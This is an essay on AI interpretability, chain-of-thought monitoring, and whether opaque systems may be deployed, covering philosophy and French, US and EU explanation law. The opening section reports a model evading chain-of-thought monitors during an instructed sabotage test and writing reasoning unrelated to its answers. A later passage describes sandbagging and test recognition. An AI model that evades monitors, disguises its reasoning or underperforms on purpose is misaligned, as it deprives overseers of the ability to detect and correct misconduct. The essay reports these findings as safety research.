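Companies also use chains of thought to supervise their models. A second model, the *monitor*, reads the reasoning and looks for signs of misconduct. *Monitorability* is how well this works. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called the technique valuable but "fragile".

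OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI gave Astra tasks, then asked a monitor, its previous leading model GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about each one. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only Astra's actions and answers, or everything. The questions were about whether a hint or other change had influenced the answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether the result had a certain property, such as cheating on a programming task.

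The score combines two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of harmless cases cleared}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It remained in two tests, one about health questions and a patient's opinion. In that test, the change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers in the same test disclosed the influence more often than Sol's did, so these results do not show that Astra is less candid in general.

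None of those tests encouraged the model to hide anything. In other tests, run in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, the company told Astra to sabotage those systems secretly while doing a normal programming job. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only the chain of thought. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor that was designed for that test and could also see its actions. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system did less well, and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that would page the security team.

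OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as instructions to avoid certain words. A model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the visible reasoning did not produce that answer.

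OpenAI does not know why control increased so much. It is fairly confident that it did not train Astra directly on the content of its reasoning to any significant degree. It found that a greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning accompanied the increase. It found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside ordinary text. If Astra cannot do this, the risk is mostly limited to tasks it can do without visible reasoning. A critic on LessWrong considers OpenAI's confidence on this point unjustified in *GPT-6 Astra*.

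OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it stays within safety and security limits better than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's own programming tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This is encouraging, but Astra is generally harder to monitor, even when the monitor has access to everything, so some of the difference could be misconduct that the monitor missed.

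The company wrote that if monitorability kept falling like this in future model generations, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misconduct. One alternative it is studying is to monitor activations directly, which would make methods for reading a model's internals more important.

### The dispute over where this is heading

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought people were right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own creations. SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes him calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

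Reliable detection of most problems still looks a long way off, though Anthropic has some time left, especially if its deadline is the end of 2027. Its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show that the new methods can find real problems before release. But nobody knows whether they find most problems, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's faults. In tests where researchers planted the faults themselves, and so had such a list, the results have been modest, as with the white-box tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. Natural language autoencoders have since outperformed other methods at investigating one model with a planted fault.

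Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for a model's exact mechanisms will probably fail. They doubted that anyone could compress a huge model into an explanation people could understand, and pointed out that years of work on one promising method after another had produced little of practical use. They recommended studying models at a higher level, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule.

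Their point about compression resembles Rao's theorem and has the same weakness, since a short explanation can still correctly identify Texas as a step towards Austin. Their point about the record is harder to dismiss, and the DeepMind results on sparse autoencoders support it. Some 2026 research has arguably moved in the direction they wanted. For example, researchers use the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders to look for concepts in the model's overall activity, which doesn't require a map of its parts.

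Nanda takes a position between these two. He argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably expose a deceptive model but is worth having as one safeguard among several. On this view, it makes sense to judge each method by whether it helps with a real task, as his team did when it compared sparse autoencoders with probes. A probe that uses little compute and catches most harmful messages then counts as a success, even if nobody can explain the rest of the model.

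Progress in explaining models also has to be measured against changes in the models themselves. In June 2026 Horvitz and West warned in *Science* that understanding of AI is falling behind. Researchers have better tools for reading activations than they had in 2025, but the chain of thought, one of their easiest sources of evidence, became less informative with one new model, Astra. Nanda's approach seems the best supported for now, because it requires neither a complete theory of these models nor an end to the research.

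### Which of this work needed open weights

Much of the best-known work on explaining models did not need open weights. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced answers, built the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and audited Opus 4.6, all using weights that only it has. OpenAI also ran its own tests of Astra's reasoning. A closed model can therefore be among the best explained, at least to its owner.

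Outsiders need open weights to check or improve these methods. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested activation oracles on the open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. Hugging Face's post reproduces a small Jacobian-lens example on an open model. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for popular open models, and anyone can try these and the Jacobian lens on such models through the Neuronpedia website. These checks show whether a method works in general, but not whether Anthropic interpreted Claude correctly.

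Outside testers may be unable to read even the written reasoning of a closed model. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 on one measure because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes.

An outsider with a similar open-weight model might have suspected that badly translated training examples caused the Russian replies. To confirm it, they would have needed the training data, which developers release only with fully open models.

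### What researchers can and cannot explain

The entries below describe what researchers had demonstrated by autumn 2026. "Explained" means that researchers tested the explanation in the cases listed and it held up.

| Question about a model | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is a known concept, such as harmful intent, present in its activity? | Explained, where labelled examples exist | Smith and colleagues found that simple probes detect it cheaply and well |
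| What were the main steps behind a short factual answer? | Explained for some inputs | Lindsey and colleagues changed the Texas step and got "Sacramento"; their graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of inputs |
| What is it working out without writing it down? | Partly explained | The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and "seven" during a silent sum, but captures at most 10% of the variation in activations |
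| Why did it misbehave in a particular case? | Partly explained | Anthropic traced the Russian replies to faulty training data; the descriptions that suggested this often contain false details |
| Does its written reasoning mention what influenced the answer? | Partly explained | Chains of thought mentioned an influential hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1; Astra's are harder to monitor than Sol's |
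| What is everything that contributed to one answer? | Not explained | Even successful attribution graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms, and leave error nodes and attention patterns unexplained |
| What are all the concepts it uses? | Not explained | Sparse autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and no complete list exists for a real model |
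| Is it free of hidden aims? | Not explained | Investigators miss many planted faults, and an oracle can overlook a concept that is present |

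## Should unexplainable systems be kept out of use?

Nobody can yet fully explain even one answer from a large language model. Whether people should still use these models depends on how much explanation the deployment principle requires, and for which decisions.

### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the principle is that nobody should deploy an AI system unless someone can explain its outputs. The weak version, which the House of Lords committee stated, is that nobody should use an unexplained system for decisions that seriously affect a person.

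The strong version rules out too much. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. He reports that it is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and notices the problem 30 seconds sooner on average. Under the strong version, the emergency service would have to switch it off until someone could explain how it recognises those patterns, and some callers would probably die.

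Robbins goes too far in saying that this software cannot cause harm. As he concedes in a footnote, operators might come to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the software detects one. We can find out whether this happens by comparing operators who have the software with operators who don't. An explanation of the voice patterns would be little help to an operator with seconds to act.

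The weak version is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't specify what counts as an explanation. If an explanation must account for every calculation, the principle bars all large neural networks from serious decisions. Most supporters ask for less than that, and what they ask for depends on which of three arguments they accept.

### The argument from contesting decisions

In 2009 the city of Washington introduced a model that rated schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

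The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh tells this story in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), and bases her argument on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, adapt their behaviour to those rules, and challenge mistakes. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them.
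2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, whether they come from an algorithm or a bureaucracy.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four are true, people have a right to explanation.

The third premise needs the most defence, because evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family. They might learn their score without knowing what it was meant to measure or knowing that they had grounds to object.

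The explanation she has in mind would require institutions to describe their rules at a high level and give reasons for them, but not to reconstruct each decision. Institutions would also have to provide experts, free of charge, to help people use this information, much as caseworkers help people who claim welfare.

One of her examples is an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits, which assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned \$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the system would assume that she had earned \$1,000 every fortnight, and could demand back the benefits she had properly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge such demands without a detailed account of their own case. This supports her view that a general rule can be enough, but the system used simple arithmetic,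 and a neural network may have no comparable rule to publicise.

Vredenburgh is fairly optimistic that simplified models of a network can fill this gap. The known failures of post-hoc explanations make that doubtful, and she accepts that it may not be possible to simplify some systems accurately. In those cases, she would rule out an opaque procedure if the stakes are high, it distributes harms or entitlements, and people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She would allow vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, where applicants mainly need to be as well informed as their competitors. The right she defends therefore supports the weak version of the principle, but only for some serious decisions.

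In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject even that. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

Anna's refused loan supports their argument. She can correct a false entry in her record and learn what would have changed the result without anyone understanding the network. If the model disadvantages women, an auditor who compares thousands of decisions is much more likely to notice than she is.

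But she needs someone with the authority to change the decision. If the person who hears her appeal only checks that the model rejected her, the appeal is worthless. A proper review requires someone who can judge her case by their own reasoning, so a bank that keeps an opaque model still has to employ people who could decide such cases without it.

### The argument from errors that tests miss

An explanation can also help the people who build and run a system. This argument has three premises:

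1. A model can pass its tests for a bad reason, because the tests share a flaw with its training data.
2. The bad reason can cause serious harm when conditions change.
3. An explanation can reveal the bad reason before that happens.

Demichelis describes an image classifier that confused wolves with snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have scored very well in tests on similar pictures. A tool that highlights the pixels behind each answer would show that the classifier was relying on the snow.

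*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent home people who needed urgent treatment. Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

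Critics of the principle reply that the prediction was correct, since asthmatic patients were less likely to die under the care hospitals normally gave them. The mistake would have been to use a prediction that assumed normal care to decide who should receive that care, and a trial of that use would have exposed it. This is true, but the trial would have put patients at risk, whereas inspecting the readable model revealed the problem without that risk.

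Another weakness of the argument is that explanations reveal only the errors readers can recognise. Doctors knew at once that the asthma rule was dangerous because they already knew about asthma. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a patient's exact eye colour. Nobody could tell from the explanation alone whether this was a mistake or a discovery, so researchers would have to test it.

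### Medicines that nobody can explain

The best-known objection to the principle comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Few people think doctors should have withheld either drug until someone could explain it.

Some bad medical treatments have also had plausible explanations. Surgeons used to remove large amounts of tissue from women with breast cancer because they reasoned that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The organisers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements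 were developing more cancer and dying more often than those who weren't.

Some bioethicists conclude that hospitals should judge AI as they judge drugs, by carefully testing whether it works. If a hospital chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one, it will miss diseases that it could have found.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) give this position a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, checks that small changes do not upset the results, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. People similarly rely on thermometers, usually without knowing how they work.

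Durán and Jongsma add that justified belief in a result is not enough to justify acting on it. A reliable model might predict that an operation would add two years to a patient's life, but the patient may prefer a shorter life without the operation. The model's accuracy does not settle the choice, so the doctor still has to discuss it with the patient.

The comparison with drugs is persuasive for a system with one narrow job, and it sets a demanding standard. The hospital would need to test the system against current practice in a trial on patients like its own, and keep checking the results afterwards. A good score on old records would not be enough, just as a promising result in mice is not enough to get a drug approved.

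### Whether a chatbot can be tested like a drug

Regulators approve a drug for specific conditions and doses, but a general-purpose language model has no such list of approved uses. The same model can summarise a patient's notes and suggest a dose, and a successful trial of the summaries would provide little evidence about the quality of the dose suggestions. Doctors do sometimes prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but almost all uses of a general-purpose model are of this kind.

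In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) treat black-box predictors and general-purpose models as separate types because a conclusion about AI in government drawn from one may not hold for the other. Most of the philosophical debate about opaque systems concerns models that produce a score or a diagnosis, so applying it to chatbots requires care.

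Rare failures are a problem even for a single use. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each case, and cases are independent, the chance that it passes $n$ cases without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A tester needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is feasible for a program that reads X-rays. It is much harder for a model that holds long conversations, because experts have to judge each conversation and new users will raise subjects that the testers did not include.

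Unlike a drug, a language model may also respond to being in a trial. It may behave well because it recognises a test, or hide its abilities, which is known as sandbagging. The results would then be misleading about the model's behaviour or abilities outside the trial. This is a reason to want some evidence from inside the model as well, although current methods for obtaining it are unreliable.

Hospitals can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently when tested by first running it on real cases without letting it affect anyone's treatment. Its inputs are then the same as in ordinary use, so they give little sign that a test is under way. This would not expose a backdoor whose trigger never came up during the test. The hospital would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model, since the results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

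Drug-style testing can therefore support using a particular version of a model, with fixed instructions and tools, for a defined task, but not using the model in general. Anyone who says that a chatbot has been "tested" needs to specify the task it was tested for.

### The argument from public reasons

In the arguments so far, explanations matter because they make decisions fairer or more accurate. Some philosophers think that officials owe people reasons even when the decision is correct. Suppose a government uses a model that decides visa applications correctly 99% of the time. An applicant who asks why she was refused hears only that the system is very accurate.

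The argument against this practice runs as follows:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if the public can know how officials use it and can challenge them.
2. Officials who follow a system they cannot explain cannot tell the public why they used their power as they did.
3. They should therefore not use such systems to exercise that power.

Seth Lazar defends a requirement of this kind. He argues that opaque systems may make it impossible to satisfy, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary by his research group, MINT Lab. The requirement also resembles existing practice, since Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected.

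When people are given the reasons for a decision, they can object to the rule behind it as well as to mistakes in applying it. In an example from Rystrøm and colleagues, a benefits program rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule looks neutral but may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Applicants can make that objection only if they are told the rule.

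Karlan and Kugelberg object that supporters of this argument demand more of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science. For example, a government may evacuate a town because of a storm forecast that hardly anyone in the town could understand. It can justify the evacuation by pointing out that such forecasts are usually right.

But the forecast is about the weather, and the government treats everyone in the affected area alike. A visa refusal singles out one person, supposedly because of something about her. If the government cannot say what that is, she cannot tell whether it refused her on a lawful ground. The argument is therefore most convincing for decisions about punishment, visas and welfare, and others in which the law allows officials to act only on certain grounds. It has little force against a city that uses an opaque model to predict which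 water pipes will burst.

### Attaching the rule to the decision

Robbins would draw the line in a similar place. He argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, he demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks a rule that AI must be explainable would be as odd as a rule that children must be.

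This is an objection to the strong version of the principle, though it is often presented as an objection to the principle as a whole. Robbins is stricter than many supporters of the weak version. He thinks machine learning should not be used to make decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing a loan, even with explanation tools.

He reasons that an explanation is useful only if a person can check whether the model relied on acceptable considerations. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Demichelis similarly observes that building rigid rules into a neural network to make it explainable would remove its advantage over old-fashioned AI.

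The catch is less serious than it looks, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A bank may be sure that debt, income and missed payments are fair grounds for a decision, and still need data to learn how much each should count. People can also recognise a good answer that they could not have programmed a computer to find. If a language model's answer is that clause 14 of a contract allows early termination, a lawyer can check this by reading the clause, even though no list of rules could find such a clause in every possible contract.

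Robbins's dividing line also needs adjustment. He lists the detection of cancerous moles among the tasks that need no explanation, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a false negative can leave a cancer untreated. He acknowledges that one such system worked badly on dark skin, and rightly treats this as a question of how well the system works for different people. This example suggests that serious consequences alone do not make an explanation necessary. A patient with a suspicious mole mainly needs the right answer, while someone the state punishes is also entitled to know why.

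### The comparison with human decision-makers

Loan officers, judges and doctors cannot always explain themselves either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in two premises before rejecting it:

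1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Psychology offers some support for the first premise. People often sincerely give reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think opaque algorithms trouble people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. A judge's written reasons may be as much a post-hoc explanation as any that a language model produces.

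The second premise does not follow as easily. If loan officers are as opaque as neural networks, the bank may need to improve both. Equally opaque decision-makers can also pose different risks. A prejudiced officer might handle 500 applications a year, and a rejected applicant could try a colleague, whereas a model with the same prejudice might handle 500,000 and give the same answer at every branch.

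Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than human decision makers in two kinds of situation. Another reason for a double standard is that people have long experience of how tired, biased or careless officials go wrong, and institutions have built appeals and second opinions around those faults. People have much less experience of a system that writes fluent legal advice and then invents a court case.

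A fair comparison also has to include what is easier to check in a machine than in a person. An auditor can give a model 10,000 loan applications, change only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would get tired and soon notice the pattern. It is reasonable to expect more from the model on this kind of question because its owner can answer it more easily.

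### What explanations do to people's judgment

Each of these arguments assumes that explanations help the people who receive them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's predictions. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so differences in people's performance came from what they could see.

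People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so the result might not apply to experts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases included a model's predictions, and some of those also included images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

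| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

The last two rows matter most for the argument from error detection. The explanations should have helped clinicians reject the biased model's advice, but the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant.

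Later studies have had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations made no significant difference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

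Explanations can sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations made people less likely to accept bad advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations improve decisions only if they help a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not.

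That fits the difference between a heat map and clause 14. The heat map shows which parts of the image affected the model's output, but a doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right, while a lawyer can settle whether the system's answer is right by reading the clause. Martens and colleagues warn that poor explanations can create an illusion of accountability, and a law that requires only "an explanation" would not distinguish useful explanations from poor ones.

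### When a readable model is worth more errors

These findings matter when an organisation has to choose between accuracy and readability. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 cases to decide. An opaque model gets 800 wrong and a readable model gets 1,000 wrong. Staff then review the decisions and correct some of the errors. The readable model leaves fewer errors only if its explanations help staff correct over 200 more than they would with the opaque one.

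If staff catch a share $a$ of the opaque model's errors and a share $b$ of the readable model's, the readable one is better when

$$1000(1-b) < 800(1-a), \quad\text{or}\quad b > 0.2 + 0.8a.$$

| Errors staff catch with the opaque model | Errors that remain | Errors staff must catch with the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 800 | More than 200 (20%) |
| 200 (25%) | 600 | More than 400 (40%) |
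| 400 (50%) | 400 | More than 600 (60%) |

The calculation assumes that staff never overturn a correct decision. If the explanations led them to overturn 50 more correct decisions than before, they would have to catch over 250 more errors to compensate. Given the experiments, the office should not assume that explanations will help staff catch that many. It could try both models on a sample of cases whose correct answers it already knows, and count the errors that remain after staff review.

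The office may not face this choice, because readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on data in tables. It should first check whether the opaque model is more accurate. Claimants can also catch errors that staff miss, if they receive reasons they can check. An error corrected on a claimant's appeal counts towards the 200 as much as one an official notices, although the claimant may have gone months without money in the meantime.

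If the readable model still makes more errors after all this, the argument from public reasons still favours it for a decision such as stopping someone's disability payments, because the office owes that person a reason and a lower error rate doesn't provide one. But the argument's supporters then have to accept that more people will wrongly lose payments, and they need to be able to defend that to those people too.

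## Laws that make use depend on an explanation

A benefits office that cannot explain why its software stopped someone's payments may already be breaking the law. French public bodies, American lenders and European credit bureaus all have to account for automated decisions in some way. These legal requirements are practical examples of a deployment threshold, a condition that a system must meet before anyone may use it for a given purpose.

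None of these rules has been tested much on language models, so the following case is invented. Marie claims housing benefit. The savings limit is €6,000 and her account holds €9,000, but she says that €5,000 of it belongs to her mother. A language model reads her file and drafts a letter refusing the claim on the grounds that her evidence about the money is too weak. The deciding factor was actually a note that she had once missed an appointment, which the letter doesn't mention. Experiments with hints have shown that models can leave out an influence in this way.

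### French public decisions

France has one of the strictest rules. A 2018 law allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that some algorithms rewrite their own rules as they learn, so officials would not know which rules they had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel, which checks laws against the constitution, addressed this objection in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018).

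It upheld the law because of the safeguards attached to it. The administration must state in its decision that it used an algorithm, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. She can appeal to the administration, which must not rely on the algorithm alone in deciding the appeal, and she can then go to court. An algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

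The public body must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that no public body may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

This does not rule out machine learning, because most language models stay fixed after training until somebody replaces them and so do not revise their rules during use. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. Marie's office could show her the model's instructions and list the documents it had processed, but it could not explain in detail how these produced the refusal. If no official reviewed the letter, the refusal would probably be unlawful. An automated decision on a disability claim would fail the legal test sooner, because it would involve health data.

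Fixed rules do not guarantee an explanation either. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even when people write all the rules of a benefits system, thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow.

Under the decision, a public body also cannot base its own decisions on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. A supplier that insists on keeping its algorithm secret therefore cannot sell the French state a system for fully automatic decisions.

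These limits apply only when the algorithm decides alone. If an official signs Marie's letter, French administrative law still entitles her to know how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to her case. An office using a scorecard could copy this information from a table, but it is hard to say what a truthful answer about weighting would look like for a language model.

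### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. If Anna, whose bank refused her a loan, had applied to an American lender, the lender would have had 30 days after receiving her complete application to tell her its decision.

The official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

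The regulation requires little detail. The lender must name the factors that counted against an applicant, but not how or why they did, so "length of residence" is enough and it need not say "too short a period of residence". If the age of her car counted against her, the lender must name it even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

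Lenders have some choice about which reasons count as principal. With a scoring system, they may look for the factors on which Anna fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With invented figures, the two methods can disagree:

| Factor | Anna's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
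| **Payment history** | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| **Time in job** | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Payment history ranks first by one method and time in job by the other. The order matters little if the letter mentions both. But a lender with a dozen similar factors could push one of them out of the top four by changing the comparison group, just as the choice of baseline changes Shapley values.

The CFPB applied the duty to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender could not defend itself by saying that its technology was too complicated to understand. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes the circular as saying that lenders may not use black-box models "when doing so means [creditors] cannot provide the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal. A note to the circular added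 that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate those approximations, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They included another circular (CFPB, 2023), on whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist when those were not the real ones.

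The duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. In August 2026 the commentary still required accurate reasons, and a lender that cannot find out which factors its model used cannot reliably supply them. The explicit warning about post-hoc explanations has been withdrawn, so a lender may find it easier to argue that a SHAP score is accurate enough. That argument would be risky, because, as Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) cautions, state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

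The Dodd-Frank financial reforms extended the time applicants have to bring a civil action from two years to five, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The reforms also gave the CFPB authority to enforce the Act against banks and credit unions with more than \$10 billion in assets. Other agencies supervise smaller ones.

If Marie's office were a lender, its letter would fail the American standard because it omits the missed appointment, which was a principal reason for the draft refusal.

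### A "meaningful" explanation in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment that her credit was too poor.

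The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual, and Marie's office could produce one without understanding the model. It would need to run her file several times with the note about the appointment and several times without it, because the model's answers can vary. If the model refused her in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 4 of 20 without it, the office would have good evidence that the note mattered, regardless of the reason given in the letter.

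The Court was more accommodating about trade secrets than the French decision. A company that claims secrecy has to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The company may therefore be able to keep using the system even if the person receives only part of what she asked for. But national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

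These rules may still apply to Marie's case even if an official signed the letter. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Drafting a letter that officials almost always sign looks similar, although the Court has not ruled on such a case.

### The AI Act's two audiences

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and most systems that assess creditworthiness.

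Article 13 requires the provider of a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 86 says a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

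The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is doubtful that people can make much use of it before the high-risk duties apply.

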